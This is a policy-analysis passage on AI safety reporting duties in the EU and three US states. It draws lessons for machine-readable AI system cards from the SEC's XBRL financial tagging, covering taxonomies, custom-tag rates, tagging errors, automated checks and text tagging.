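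The European report is much more thorough. Under the European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025), a developer describes how it built the model, explains in detail why the risks are acceptable, and states the foreseeable conditions in which that reasoning would no longer hold. The Code also covers more risks, such as large-scale manipulation.

The lower threshold also covers more models. The think tank CSIS, in *Toward a Federal Framework*, used Epoch AI's estimates from May 2026 to count three models above the American threshold and about fifteen between the two thresholds. The count of three is probably too low, because developers often keep their computing figures secret.

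### What one document can do

Suppose Osprey, the hypothetical developer from the earlier examples, has $2 billion in yearly revenue and releases a model in all four places on March 1, 2027. The model was trained with 2 × 10²⁶ operations. Osprey could write one full report that meets the EU Code and send it to the AI Office. It could then remove sensitive details, add any basic facts the states ask for, and publish the result as a system card.

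The redaction rules allow this. All three states let developers remove what they must to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. Developers must describe and justify each removal as far as those concerns permit, and keep the full text for five years. The AI Office receives the full version, except for anything national security law forbids the developer to share. The Code requires a public summary only where it would help people assess or reduce the risks, and the system card could serve as that summary.

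The same approach works for the safety framework. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025) draws mainly on the EU Code and also on California's law. For both documents, the developer can meet the strictest requirement on each point, because none of these laws seems to forbid what another requires.

If Osprey had used only 5 × 10²⁵ operations, its developer would have to file a report with the EU but not with the states. A reader in California could then know less about the model than an official in Brussels.

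Some duties need separate documents however well Osprey writes its report:

- Illinois requires an independent auditor to write a report each year from 2028. A bill in the New York State Senate would add outside verification there as well.
- New York and Illinois, like California, want regular confidential summaries of the risks from internal use.
- New York and Illinois want a statement of who owns the developer, renewed every two years in New York and every year in Illinois.
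- Each place wants a report when something goes seriously wrong.

Incident reports are the hardest to combine. California allows 15 days, while New York and Illinois allow 72 hours from when the developer has good reason to believe an incident has happened. All three shorten this to 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger. CSIS lists EU deadlines of two to 15 days, depending on the harm. Osprey could meet every deadline by working to the shortest, but the definitions of an incident also differ. If thieves stole its model and nobody was hurt, Osprey would have to tell the EU within five days, but the theft alone would not count as a critical safety incident in any of the three states.

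Mutual recognition could reduce this work, but so far the states offer it only for federal rules. California and New York may accept an equivalent federal rule for incident reports. Illinois may accept one in place of its whole law if the federal rule also requires independent audits. Congress could instead override the state laws, a question the proposed FRONTIER Act raises.

Filing a single report would not make Osprey's results comparable with Larch's. Legislators in California and New York said that the public needs "mandatory, standardized, and objective" information, but none of the state laws standardises a test. The EU Code calls for more evidence but lets developers express a risk as a word such as "moderate", a range of probabilities or a score.

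Legislators have left room for others to standardise the tests. All three state laws require large developers to explain how they incorporate national and international standards into their frameworks, although Illinois's framework duty starts only in 2028. A good testing standard could therefore gain some legal weight without a new law, because developers would have to say how they had used it. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* also allows a new state office to consider additional reporting requirements, which might include the number of attempts and the tools used in each test.

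Illinois has created a more immediate need for common rules. A system card can satisfy the Act's content requirements, but a separate paragraph requires machine-readable summaries, so an ordinary PDF may not be enough. The Act doesn't name a file format or a set of labels. If Larch called its result "virology accuracy" and Osprey called its own "biology score", software couldn't determine whether the two labels meant the same thing.

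## How XBRL makes a filing readable by machines

In finance, companies avoid this problem by taking their labels from a shared dictionary, called a taxonomy. XBRL also attaches to each number the details software needs to interpret it, such as the currency and year.

### One tagged number

Suppose a company called Fernhill had revenue of $4.25 billion in 2025. Its annual report has a table headed "in millions of dollars", with 4,250 in the revenue row. A person can work out the meaning from the heading, the row and the column. Software that finds only "4,250" can't tell whether it is dollars, employees or tonnes of steel. In the filed document, the figure therefore sits inside a tag like this one:

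```
<ix:nonFraction name="us-gaap:Revenues" contextRef="FY2025"
  unitRef="USD" scale="6" decimals="-6"
  format="ixt:num-dot-decimal">4,250</ix:nonFraction>
```

| Part of the tag | Meaning |
|---|---|
| `name` | The element, or dictionary entry, that the figure reports. The prefix `us-gaap` identifies the US accounting taxonomy. |
| `contextRef` | The context, defined once elsewhere in the file: Fernhill's SEC identification number and the period from January 1 to December 31, 2025 |
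| `unitRef` | US dollars |
| `scale` | Multiply the printed figure by 10⁶ |
| `decimals` | The figure is accurate to the nearest million |
| `format` | The comma separates thousands |

Negative numbers need one more attribute. Accounts usually show a loss of $120 million as (120), so the company tags the 120 and adds `sign="-"`. Many companies also put costs in brackets, because the reader has to subtract them. But the element for cost of revenue already means a cost, so the company tags that figure as positive.

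If $1.5 billion of Fernhill's revenue came from cloud services, the company would tag that figure with the same element and add a product-type dimension with the value "cloud services" to the figure's context. A fact without dimensions applies to the whole company. Dimensions let the taxonomy define revenue once instead of separately for every product and country.

### What the taxonomy adds

The taxonomy gives each element a label, a definition and, where one exists, a reference to the accounting rule behind it. It also records whether the element covers a period, as revenue does, or a single date, as a cash balance does, so software can reject a cash balance tagged with a whole year.

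Calculation links define how elements add up. Gross profit, for example, is revenue minus the cost of revenue. If Fernhill's cost of revenue is $1,700 million, its gross profit should be $2,550 million, and software will flag a filing that gives $2,650 million. These checks catch only inconsistencies, so they would miss the error if Fernhill tagged the whole table as thousands instead of millions, because every sum would still work. Basic calculation links also compare only facts with the same context, so checking that the revenue from each product adds up to the total requires a separate rule.

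Presentation links specify the order and headings of the facts, so software can display them as a normal income statement. Each company supplies these links with its filing and can keep its own layout.

### Comparing two companies

Fernhill's competitor Dunmore reports in thousands, so its table shows revenue of 3,910,400. A program that copied the printed figures would make Dunmore look about 900 times larger than Fernhill. Dunmore's tag has a scale of 3, so software multiplies the printed figure by 1,000 and gets $3.91 billion.

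The SEC's *EDGAR Application Programming Interfaces (APIs)* describes a free service that collects one fact from every company that reported it. This is the part of the query that asks for revenue in US dollars for the calendar year 2025:

```
frames/us-gaap/Revenues/USD/CY2025
```

The answer would include these two rows:

| Company | Period | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Fernhill | January 1 to December 31, 2025 | 4,250,000,000 |
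| Dunmore | October 1, 2024 to September 30, 2025 | 3,910,400,000 |

The periods differ because companies choose when their financial years end, and the service matches each financial year to the closest calendar year. If prices rose sharply in late 2025, Fernhill's figure would include the rise and Dunmore's would not.

The service covers only facts about a whole company that are tagged with standard elements, so it leaves out the custom elements that companies create when they find nothing suitable in the taxonomy. A search for the standard element `Revenues` would also miss the many companies that tag their sales with a narrower standard element, for revenue from contracts with customers, which excludes some income such as rent. An analyst could search for both elements and combine the results, but would then have to check which companies also earn rent.

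### One document for people and machines

At first, American companies filed their accounts both as a web page and as a separate XBRL file that people could read only with special software. The two versions could be inconsistent. The XBRL version was also hard to display well, because companies used different elements and no single layout suited them all.

Inline XBRL puts the tags inside the web page. XBRL International's *Inline XBRL Part 0* (2026) explains that browsers ignore tags they don't recognise and show only the text. Extraction software ignores the layout, collects the tagged facts and builds a conventional XBRL file from them. The SEC adopted inline filing in 2018 and phased it in from the largest companies in 2019 to the smallest in 2021.

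Because the filing contains only one copy of each number, the human and machine versions can no longer differ, although a company can still choose the wrong tag. An AI developer could tag the scores in a system card the same way, so that software could collect them and people could still read the document.

### How the SEC introduced tagging

The SEC began a voluntary tagging programme in 2005, and just over 100 companies joined. Its 2009 rule, *Interactive Data to Improve Financial Reporting*, made tagging compulsory in three stages.

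| For periods ending on or after | Companies that had to start |
|---|---|
| June 15, 2009 | Those using US rules with more than $5 billion of shares in public hands |
| June 15, 2010 | Other large companies using US rules |
| June 15, 2011 | All remaining companies using US rules, and foreign companies using the IASB's standards |

The SEC wanted to give ordinary investors data that until then had mostly been available to large institutions. Most of the 79 comment letters it received supported compulsory tagging, but many objected to parts of the proposal. Some commenters said that investors weren't asking for tagged data and that the SEC should leave the matter to the market. Others wanted a way to check the tags independently first, or warned that custom elements could spoil comparisons. The SEC answered that a universal requirement would encourage companies to write better software, and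 that the taxonomy's yearly updates could add common custom elements.

The SEC gave companies time to learn how to tag their filings. They could submit their first tagged filing up to 30 days late. In the first year they tagged each footnote as one block of text, and after that they also had to tag the numbers inside it. For up to two years, a company that made a mistake in good faith and corrected it promptly was protected from liability for breaking the tagging rules. A company that didn't file the data couldn't use the SEC's shorter forms for selling new shares until it did.

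Foreign companies using the IASB's standards did not start tagging their filings in 2011 as planned, because the SEC didn't approve a taxonomy for them until 2017. A legal duty to tag is of little use without an approved taxonomy, and Illinois's requirement for machine-readable summaries could run into the same problem in 2027.

XBRL US, a non-profit group of companies, accounting firms and software makers, wrote the first full American taxonomy under a 2006 contract with the SEC. The FASB later took over the taxonomy and now updates it every year, so the staff who write a new accounting rule can also write the matching dictionary entries. This makes the two less likely to differ. An AI standard setter should do both jobs for the same reason.

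### The Financial Data Transparency Act

American financial regulators still collect data in many incompatible forms. The Financial Data Transparency Act, signed in December 2022, requires nine federal agencies to agree on common data standards. They missed the deadline and published their joint rule in the Federal Register (2026) on June 25. The rule took effect on October 1 but did not change anyone's reporting duties. Seven of the agencies must write their own rules, to take effect within two years of the joint rule.

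The agencies agreed on how to identify companies, dates, countries, currencies and other basic items. For companies they chose the Legal Entity Identifier, a 20-character code that is free to use and recognised internationally. Without a shared code, software might fail to match "Fernhill Inc." in one database with "Fernhill Holdings" in another, even though they are the same company.

The agencies did not choose a single file format or taxonomy. They accept any format that is, as far as practicable, searchable, machine-readable, openly available and clear about what the data mean. Some commenters feared that this freedom would leave the agencies with incompatible systems. The agencies replied that they needed room to adopt new formats, and that formats with these properties would probably work together. A single taxonomy would be difficult for local governments, for example, because some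 use the standards of the FASB's sister board while others record cash as it comes in and goes out.

The agencies were stricter about what counts as machine-readable. An ordinary PDF or web page does not qualify, because a computer can't easily process it without human help while ensuring that no meaning is lost. A system card published as a plain PDF would fail this test, although the Act does not apply to AI developers.

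Progress will probably be uneven. A consultant quoted in FedScoop's *After financial agencies’ ‘Herculean effort’ on joint data standards, the wait begins* warned that some agencies could "drag their heels" during the two years. Devitt (2026) reported in *SEC's Sanchez signals flexibility, phase-in options for FDTA rules* that final standards for state and local government bonds were still years away in September.

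### Did tagging help investors?

Because companies started tagging in three stages, researchers could compare those that had begun with those that had not. *Initial Evidence on the Market Impact of the XBRL Mandate* (Blankespoor, Miller and White, 2014) examined trading around the publication of annual reports. It measured the bid-ask spread, the gap between the prices at which dealers will buy and sell a share, which they widen when they fear that the other side knows more than they do. In the first year of tagging, spreads widened and trading fell, especially in small amounts, at the companies that had started, relative to the others. The SEC had hoped for the opposite. One explanation is that large investors already had the software and staff to use the new data, so their advantage grew.

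*Leveling the Playing Field between Large and Small Institutions* (Bhattacharya, Cho and Kim, 2018) found a more favourable result. After tagging began, small investment institutions' response to annual reports grew stronger relative to that of large ones. Both findings can be right, because a small fund has analysts who can use a database and a small individual investor usually doesn't. The first study also covers a period when the tags contained many errors and few programs could read them.

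In *Effects of the SEC's XBRL Mandate on Financial Reporting Comparability*, Dhole, Lobo and colleagues (2015) found that companies' accounts became less comparable after the mandate, and linked this partly to custom elements. Tagging doesn't change how a company measures its revenue, so other changes in the years after the financial crisis may explain some of the decline. The result is still evidence against the claim that a data format alone makes reports comparable.

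Tagging may also change what companies choose to report, though the SEC intended its rule to have no effect on the content of accounts. *The Impact of Information Processing Costs on Firm Disclosure Choice* (Blankespoor, 2019) found that companies put more numbers in their footnotes once they had to tag those numbers in detail. A likely reason is that a figure is more worth publishing when investors can find and use it easily.

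None of these studies measures the full long-term effect. The largest companies started tagging their accounts first, and they had the least to gain because investors already had plenty of information about them. Since 2011 almost every American listed company has had to tag its accounts, which leaves researchers with no good comparison group.

The costs are easier to measure, though they vary a lot. In 2018, the American Institute of CPAs, which helped create XBRL, surveyed 1,032 listed companies worth $75 million or less. Those that paid an outside firm to do all the work spent an average of $5,850 a year, down 45% since 2014, and a median of $2,500. Also in 2018, the stock exchange Nasdaq surveyed 151 listed companies and found a median cost of $7,500 a quarter and an average of $20,000. Much of the difference probably comes from company size, since the first survey covered only small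 companies.

AI developers could easily afford bills of this size. The taxonomy would cost more, because writing definitions for five companies takes nearly as much work as for 5,000.

### Could a language model replace the tags?

Language models can now read a long report and put its figures into a table, but readers may still need tags to know whether two companies mean the same thing by a figure.

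*FinTagging* (Wang, Qian and colleagues, 2025) tested models on two tagging skills separately, using 142 annual reports filed with the SEC between 2023 and 2025. The reports contained about 261,000 tagged numbers. Models first had to find the numbers and identify their type, such as an amount of money or a percentage, and then match each number to one of the 17,688 elements in the American taxonomy.

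DeepSeek-V3, the best of the 13 language models at both tasks, found 84% of the numbers, although about 41% of its answers were wrong. It chose the right element only 19% of the time, partly because the test used a search program to give it a shortlist of 200 elements. The right one was on that list only about a third of the time. But even when the right element was always among the choices, the model's accuracy rose only to 21%.

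The companies' own tags served as the answer key, so a model could be marked wrong for disagreeing with a tag that was itself a mistake. Such mistakes are unlikely to explain much of the result. Analysts who checked nearly 2,000 passages and tables from the reports agreed with each other 96% of the time about whether the existing tags were right.

DeepSeek-V3 dates from 2024, and the other models are of a similar age. Today's best models are far more capable and would probably score much higher, especially if they could search the taxonomy themselves, so the low scores are poor evidence of what AI can do now. The large gap between the two tasks is more informative because it shows that finding a number is a separate skill from choosing between similar definitions. *XBRLTagRec* (Hu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) also identifies very similar elements as the main difficulty for earlier automatic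 tagging systems.

A good language model would sometimes do better than the tags. Suppose one travel website buys hotel rooms and resells them for $100 each, while another only arranges bookings and keeps $15 of every $100. Under American rules the first reports $100 of revenue and the second $15, and both can correctly tag their figure with the element `Revenues`. A simple query of the tags would make the first website look almost seven times larger on the same number of bookings. A model that read the footnotes could explain the difference.

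But no model can recover a fact that the company left out. If Osprey, in the earlier example, published its virology score without mentioning the five attempts per question, a model could read the score but could not determine whether it was comparable with Larch's. A data format can require the number of attempts, and software can reject a report that leaves that field blank.

Tags also make the company responsible for what a number means. When Fernhill tags a figure as `Revenues`, it states in an official filing that the figure fits the definition. When an investor's model classifies an untagged figure as revenue, that is only the investor's interpretation, and another investor's model may classify it differently. Without tags, an AI developer whose score looked alarming could say that the reader's model had misclassified it.

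Ashley Nelle-Davis of the Data Foundation, a non-profit that promotes data standards, told FedScoop that standardized data make it quicker to check an AI system's output. An analyst who suspects an error in a model's table can compare the number with the tagged figure instead of searching the report.

Language models weaken the case for tagging by hand. A company could have a model propose the tags and ask an accountant to check them. Hu and colleagues designed their system to speed up this kind of work. For AI safety reports, a current model could already collect most of the published scores from a few dozen system cards, and a researcher could check the results in a day or two. A common format would therefore save less reading time than XBRL did in 2009, and its required fields would be more useful than the time saved.

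## Custom labels and tagging errors

Tags make figures comparable only if companies choose the same element for the same item and fill it in correctly. The American taxonomy has more than 17,000 elements but doesn't cover everything companies report, so the SEC lets them create custom elements. In 2024, about one in six line-item tags in the average company's annual report was custom.

### One figure, two labels

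The rule quoted in the SEC's *U.S. GAAP* (2024) allows a company to create a custom element only if the taxonomy has no appropriate standard one. A different name for the same thing does not justify a custom element, so a company that calls its figure "gross margin", for example, should use the standard element for gross profit.

Sometimes a company does need its own element. The owners of a limited liability company hold membership interests instead of shares, so guidance from XBRL US (2012) said such companies could create an element for the percentages their owners hold. The element describes the company accurately, but it has no counterpart in other companies' filings. Even if two companies choose the same name for an element, software treats the two elements as different because each carries its own company's prefix.

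Suppose Fernhill and Dunmore, the hypothetical competitors from the previous section, both report gross profit. Fernhill uses the standard element, and Dunmore creates one when it shouldn't:

```
us-gaap:GrossProfit     2,550,000,000
dunmore:GrossMargin     2,190,000,000
```

An analyst then asks the SEC's free service for every company's gross profit in 2025:

```
frames/us-gaap/GrossProfit/USD/CY2025
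```

| Company | Value |
|---|---|
| Fernhill | 2,550,000,000 |

Dunmore is missing, and the analyst gets no warning. If these were the only two companies in the industry, the analyst would put average gross profit at $2.55 billion instead of $2.37 billion. Firms that sell financial data spend heavily on sorting custom elements into standard categories, according to Tauriello (2025) of XBRL US. They would not have had to do this for Dunmore if it had spent a few minutes looking for the right element.

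### How common custom elements are

The SEC's staff calculate each company's custom tag rate, the share of its tags for line items (facts such as revenue or cash) that the company created itself, and average the rates across companies. The count leaves out headings and the values of dimensions, such as "cloud services". Until 2020 it also left out text tags, so later figures are not strictly comparable with earlier ones.

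For companies using US rules, the average was 20% in 2014, as Compliance Week reported, and 17% in 2019. It was 18% in 2023 and 17% in 2024, according to XBRL US (2025). The SEC's analyses also break the rate down by size:

| Type of company | 2017 | 2018 | 2019 | 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large accelerated filers | 18% | 18% | 16% | 20% |
| Accelerated filers | 18% | 18% | 18% | 20% |
| Non-accelerated filers | 21% | 18% | 17% | 21% |
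| Smaller reporting companies | 16% | 16% | 17% | 19% |

Large accelerated filers have at least $700 million of shares in public hands. Accelerated filers are mostly mid-sized, and non-accelerated filers are mostly small. Smaller reporting companies generally have less than $250 million of shares in public hands, and in the later years many of them also appear in another row. By 2024 the rate for the top two groups had fallen to 16%.

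The SEC's *Staff Observations of Custom Tag Rates* (2014) found that, in the main financial statements, companies below the large accelerated group had almost twice the custom tag rate of larger ones, although smaller companies' accounts should be simpler. Small companies also made up 96% of a sample of companies that had created more than half of their own tags. Three outside tagging firms served 64% of these small companies, so the software or service a company bought probably caused many of its custom tags.

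Foreign companies that use the IASB's standards create more custom labels than American companies do. The SEC's *IFRS* (2024) shows their rate in the main statements rising from 16% in 2017 to 21% in 2021, where it stayed through 2023. With the notes included, the rate rose from 40% in 2017 to 42% in 2023, after a peak of 43%. A likely reason for the gap is that the IFRS taxonomy follows the text of the standards, which leave companies more freedom in choosing line items. Inexperience doesn't explain it, because American companies had a rate of 11% in their main statements in 2011, the first year all of them had to tag, compared with 16% for the foreign companies in their own first year.

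### When a custom element is worth having

The SEC staff found in 2014 that large companies with many custom elements mostly had good reasons for them. These companies tended to copy the definition of a similar standard element and change the wording to show how their own item differed. A reader could see what the item resembled and why the standard element didn't fit.

Many other custom elements prevented comparisons that standard elements would have allowed. *Text analysis in financial disclosures* (2021) describes a study of filings from April 2009 to June 2010, which found that 40% of the custom elements had an equivalent in the taxonomy. Companies were new to tagging then, but the problem continued. *FinTagging*, by Wang and colleagues, describes a later project that compared the wording of nearly 200,000 custom tags from 2009 to 2022 with standard elements and found plausible matches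 for a substantial share. Elements with similar wording can differ in meaning, so someone who knows accounting would still have to check the matches.

Heavy use of custom tags can also be a sign of poor record-keeping. *Excessive custom XBRL tag usage in 10-K filings and SEC oversight* (2025) found that companies with weak internal controls created more of them. It also found that custom tags made reports more informative for investors after SEC review. This suggests that needless custom tags obscure the information that useful ones carry.

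If many companies invent the same element, the taxonomy probably has a gap. XBRL International's *Custom tags decline* (2025) suggests that such gaps may be why the rate of custom tags for the largest companies did not fall in 2024.

### Five kinds of tagging error

A company can also make mistakes with standard elements.

| Error | Example | What software reads |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong element | A company tags staff pay in shares as a general expense | An ordinary expense, with nothing to show that the company paid no cash |
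| Wrong sign | It prints a loss of $120 million as (120) but leaves out the minus sign in the tag | A profit of $120 million |
| Wrong scale | It leaves three zeros off $325 million | $325,000 |
| Wrong period | It attaches 2025 revenue to the context for 2024 | Revenue in the wrong year |
| Invalid combination | It puts "Germany" in the dimension for products | A product called Germany |

The example of pay in shares comes from Romanek's *The Ten Most Common XBRL Errors for Form 10-Ks*, and the example of missing zeros comes from Compliance Week's *Errors Persist Into 2014 Year End XBRL Filings*. Scale errors are often easy to spot because the result is absurd, but a wrong element is more dangerous when the number looks plausible. *Reclassified to Conform* (Martin, 2026) reports that the software company Palantir once attached three years of numbers to the wrong lines of a financial statement.

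In the first large count, in 2010, XBRL US found 18,695 errors in about 3,400 filings, or five or six per filing. The filings contained more than 1.6 million tagged facts, so the error rate was just over 1%, as CFO reported. The program used for the count could detect only some kinds of mistake. Companies were about to move from roughly 300 tagged elements each to 3,000. At the same error rate, a filing with 3,000 tagged facts would contain about 35 errors.

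Newer data measure different things, so they don't show whether that rate has fallen. Martin checked 104,408 totals in 2,826 annual reports from 200 randomly chosen American companies. Only 87.7% added up exactly as the companies had declared they should. When every part of a total had a number, 98.7% added up, so most of the failures came from missing data. The SEC's filing system, EDGAR, accepts a report even if its totals don't add up.

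*FinAuditing* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) collected 4,545 error messages about filings by 372 companies from 2020 to 2024. The most common type, at 12.5%, concerned how companies arranged elements relative to one another. Negative values where none should appear made up 8.1%, and dimensions with the wrong kind of value made up 6.9%. These are shares of the errors found, so they don't show how often companies get a tag right.

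### Automated checks

The messages in *FinAuditing* came from rules written by the Data Quality Committee, which XBRL US set up in 2015. Companies can run the rules for free before they file. *How Much of a Calculation-Error Rate Is Not Arithmetic* (Beskorovainyi, 2026) describes three of them. One lists elements that should never be negative, another adds up the parts of a total, and the third checks whether a breakdown, such as revenue by product, matches the company-wide figure. The rules flag a conflict but cannot identify which number is wrong.

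Errors covered by the first set of rules fell 64% between the first quarter of 2015 and the first quarter of 2016, according to XBRL US (2016). They fell 70% at large accelerated filers and 60% at smaller companies. XBRL US was measuring its own programme, and companies were gaining experience anyway, but such a large fall in one year suggests the rules helped a good deal.

The committee now has more than 150 checks. Pryde (2024), the head of XBRL US, explains that it publishes each proposed rule for comment and usually gives companies 60 to 90 days between approval and the effective date. Each year since 2020, the FASB has reviewed the rules and published a selection of them with its taxonomy. EDGAR notifies a company when its filing breaks one of the selected rules.

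Automated checks are much better at catching impossible numbers than needless custom elements. XBRL US's *Extension Element Name Matches US GAAP Element* (2025) describes a rule that flags a custom element if its name matches a standard one, regardless of capitalization. The rule would catch `dunmore:grossprofit` but not `dunmore:GrossMargin`.

### Letters, liability and anchoring

SEC staff can catch errors the rules miss, because they can ask a company why it needed its own element. Their software picks out custom tags, according to the SEC's *Semi-Annual Report to Congress Regarding Public and Internal Use of Machine-Readable Data* (2026). In 2023 the SEC published a sample letter to show companies what its staff look for. According to Loeb & Loeb's *Sample Letter to Companies on XBRL Disclosures* (2023), the letter covers missing tags, tags that change from one period to the next, conflicting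 share counts and inappropriate custom tags. The 2025 study of excessive custom tags found that companies used a smaller proportion of them after the SEC looked into their filings.

The threat of legal liability seems to have achieved less than the automated rules. The SEC's temporary protection for good-faith tagging mistakes ended for all companies on October 31, 2014. A few months later, experts told Compliance Week that they saw little improvement. Alex Rapp of the data firm Calcbench said that many companies didn't seem to realise that scale errors were a problem and so weren't checking for them. The average custom tag rate fell only from 20% in 2014 to 19% in 2016. Legal liability may have achieved less because a company can't respond to it by fixing errors it doesn't know about.

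The European Union tries to make custom elements less harmful by requiring companies to anchor them. Under its electronic reporting format, a listed company must link each custom element in its main statements, except subtotals, to the standard element with the closest wider meaning. For example, an airline that creates an element for revenue from seat upgrades anchors it to revenue. If a custom element combines several standard ones, the company links it to each significant part. The format began with financial years from 2020, though most countries allowed a year's delay.

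Anchoring lets software identify where an item belongs, so a search for the parts of revenue can find the seat upgrades. But the airline's figure still isn't comparable with that of an airline that includes baggage fees in the same line. Anchoring also doesn't stop companies from creating elements they don't need. The UK kept the European rules when it left the EU, and *Structured digital reporting*, from the FRC, the UK's accounting regulator, still found many unnecessary custom elements among the largest listed companies. Their custom tag rate was about 14%, down from 15% in 2023.

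### Rules for a new format

An AI standard setter should start with a small taxonomy. The CFA Institute's *For the EU Lessons to Be Learned about Digital Filings* (2021) points out that the American taxonomy is so large that companies have tagged similar items differently. A few dozen well-defined fields would be easier to use correctly, and the standard setter could add more as developers needed them.

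Developers will still need their own fields, because new models bring new kinds of test. The format should require a definition and an anchor for each one. If Osprey, the hypothetical developer from earlier sections, anchored its "biology score" to a standard field for virology tests, a search for that field would also find the score and show that it might measure something slightly different. The board could review these fields after every round of reports. With five developers, a field that two of them have invented separately probably belongs in the dictionary.

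The board should publish free checks together with the format, and the filing system should reject a report that fails the basic ones, such as one with a score above 100% or no number of attempts. The system should not reject a result only because it is surprising, since readers want to know about a sudden jump in a dangerous capability. It could have the developer confirm the number and then accept it. After a trial period, developers should be liable for errors that the checks had flagged to them.

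Fields also need to keep their meaning from one report to the next. Apple's 2021 annual report listed $880 million from issuing shares in 2020 and a separate "other" line of minus $126 million for that year. The next year's report dropped the first line and listed "other" for 2020 as $754 million, the sum of the two. Neither report was wrong, but software tracking the share line would show it as ending. Martin's method can often identify such changes from the numbers, because each annual report repeats figures from earlier years. An AI developer that renames, splits or merges a field should state which old fields the new ones replace and report the previous model's score in the new form.

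## Tagging text as well as numbers

Most of a system card is description and argument, which numeric tags can't capture. XBRL can also tag prose, from a whole chapter down to part of a sentence, and European sustainability reports depend heavily on these text tags. EFRAG's *Draft ESRS XBRL Taxonomy Architecture and Methodology* explains that text in financial reports usually gives context to a number, while text in sustainability reports is mostly information in its own right.

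### From a whole note to a single fact

Suppose Fernhill, the hypothetical company from earlier sections, writes three pages on cybersecurity in its annual report. It could tag them at five levels.

| Level | What Fernhill tags | What a reader can ask |
|---|---|---|
| Whole note | All three pages | Show me every company's cybersecurity section |
| Passage | The paragraph on how the board learns about risks | Show me only that paragraph from 50 companies |
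| Yes/no | Whether it hires outside assessors | Which companies answered no? |
| Fixed list | The type of risk, chosen from a menu | Group the risks by type |
| Number inside text | "12 days" to contain an attack | Who took longest? |

Tags can sit inside one another, so a tag around the whole note can contain all the others. A yes/no tag goes around an ordinary sentence and adds the answer:

```
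<ix:nonNumeric name="cyd:CybersecurityRiskManagementThirdPartyEngagedFlag"
  contextRef="FY2025" format="ixt:booleantrue">An outside firm
  tests our systems every year.</ix:nonNumeric>
```

A person reads the sentence, and software records "true". With only a passage tag, software could find the sentence but would still have to interpret it.

### The SEC's cybersecurity tags

A 2023 SEC rule requires listed companies to describe each year how they manage cybersecurity risk, and to report cybersecurity incidents within four business days of judging them material. The SEC's filing system has supported tags for these disclosures since September 16, 2024 (SEC, 2024).

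The SEC's current taxonomy guide (2026) has ten passage tags and six yes/no tags for annual reports. The tags follow the wording of the rule, which often requires a company to say "whether" it does something and then how. For example, one tag records whether a company has made cybersecurity part of its general risk management, and another marks the passage that explains how. Each incident gets five passage tags, for its nature, scope, timing and impact, and for anything the company doesn't know yet. An AI standard setter should copy the last tag, because a developer that has to report an incident within 72 hours will often have incomplete information.

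Companies must also tag every number in the text separately, but the taxonomy has no standard elements for those numbers. In *Draft 2024 CYD Taxonomy and Draft CYD Taxonomy Guide* (2024), XBRL US expected companies to need custom elements for many of them, such as the number of days a company took to contain an attack, and this would make the numbers hard to compare.

Yes/no tags are easy to get wrong, and the SEC's own guide seems to contain a mistake. It tags as "false" an example sentence stating that a deputy officer is responsible for cybersecurity and heads a group that reports to another officer. The tag records whether any manager or committee is responsible, so the answer should be "true". The SEC probably meant a different tag, which records whether the people responsible report to the board.

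The SEC acknowledges that companies may struggle to tag passages when one paragraph answers several questions, or when the answer to one question is spread across several places.

The SEC updated the taxonomy in March 2026, but the annual disclosure could shrink. Atkins (2026), in *SEC Chair Atkins on Reforming Regulation S-K*, invited comments on changing Regulation S-K, which contains the disclosure requirement. Commissioner Mark Uyeda has suggested streamlining the regulation's cybersecurity part, according to Mondaq's *SEC Soliciting Comments on Potential Deregulation of Public Company Disclosures*.

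### How finely to divide the text

The ISSB creates a separate tag for a piece of text only if readers can understand it on its own and companies can easily find it in their reports. Within those limits, it makes the tags as specific as possible. *IFRS Sustainability Disclosure Taxonomy 2024* (2024) has about 100 tags for text under the four main headings of the ISSB's standards, and nearly 50 yes/no and fixed-list elements. Its list of sustainability topics contains only climate, but companies can add others, such as water.

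The board kept the number of levels low so that companies wouldn't have to tag the same text several times and countries would be less likely to require different levels, which would make their companies' data harder to combine. In September 2026 the ISSB was consulting on its first update to the taxonomy, which XBRL International's *The ISSB updates its digital taxonomy* (2026) describes as fine-tuning to match recent changes to the climate standard.

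The IFRS Foundation's older accounting taxonomy divided text much more finely, because the foundation used to create an element for every distinguishable piece of narrative. The taxonomy now has 1,235 narrative elements. *IFRS Accounting Taxonomy 2025—Proposed Update 1* (2026) would remove about 400 of them and add about 100, many of them broader. For instance, a company that leases out property has one tag for information about its leasing business and three more for details such as how it manages the risks. The proposal would keep only the first, because the details make little sense apart from the rest. Comments closed on September 7.

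EFRAG's *Revised ESRS Draft List of Datapoints & Draft XBRL Taxonomy* (2026) also cuts the number of reportable elements in Europe, from 1,227 to 359, mainly because the EU simplified the underlying standards in July. The new standards rarely include "whether and how" requirements, so the taxonomy needs fewer yes/no elements. OneStop ESG's *EFRAG Publishes Draft ESRS Datapoint List, Opens Consultation Ahead of November Handover* (2026) points out that the matching list of disclosures is shorter partly because items are counted differently. For example, breakdowns by country or type of gas no longer count as separate items.

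EFRAG took comments on the draft list until October 23 and planned to hand the finished taxonomy to the EU authorities in November. It assumes that companies won't have to use the tags before financial year 2027, and it recommends adding most automated checks only after the first companies have filed. That is a reasonable precaution. Nobody had tested the earlier version on real reports, partly because no company had yet published one under the standards. EFRAG's *ESRS Set 1 XBRL Taxonomy* (2024) records that seven of the 23 experts who voted on that version made their approval conditional on a gradual start and a field test.

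An AI board could test its tags more cheaply by applying them to a dozen existing system cards. It should probably start by tagging broad passages, because a current language model can find a detail inside a passage without a separate tag for it.

### Do readers use tagged text?

There is little direct evidence. In 2024 a commenter on the European draft proposed merging or deleting 30–40% of the narrative tags, assuming that readers don't need all the detail. EFRAG's *Cover Note* (2024) reports that EFRAG rejected most of the proposal. EFRAG's *Cover note XBRL* (2024) adds that analysts and data providers confirmed in interviews that fewer tags would make the data less usable.

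These interviews are weak evidence because interviewees were predicting how they would use reports that did not yet exist, and EFRAG was defending its own design. The IFRS Foundation leaned toward the opposite view after observing that readers often prefer larger, coherent blocks of text. The two findings may reflect different readers. A data provider that processes thousands of reports wants small pieces to sort, while an investor studying ten companies wants the context. Even EFRAG's advisers had mixed views on the question in July 2026.

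It is also unclear whether tags encourage companies to use standard phrases. Blankespoor's finding that tagging led companies to add numbers to their footnotes did not cover prose, and companies write vaguely even without tags. The Social Science Research Council's *Quality over Quantity* (2025) cites a finding that 56% of Fortune 500 companies listed AI as a risk in their 2024 annual reports. AI risks had no special tags, yet SEC staff had repeatedly asked companies for more specific information about AI.

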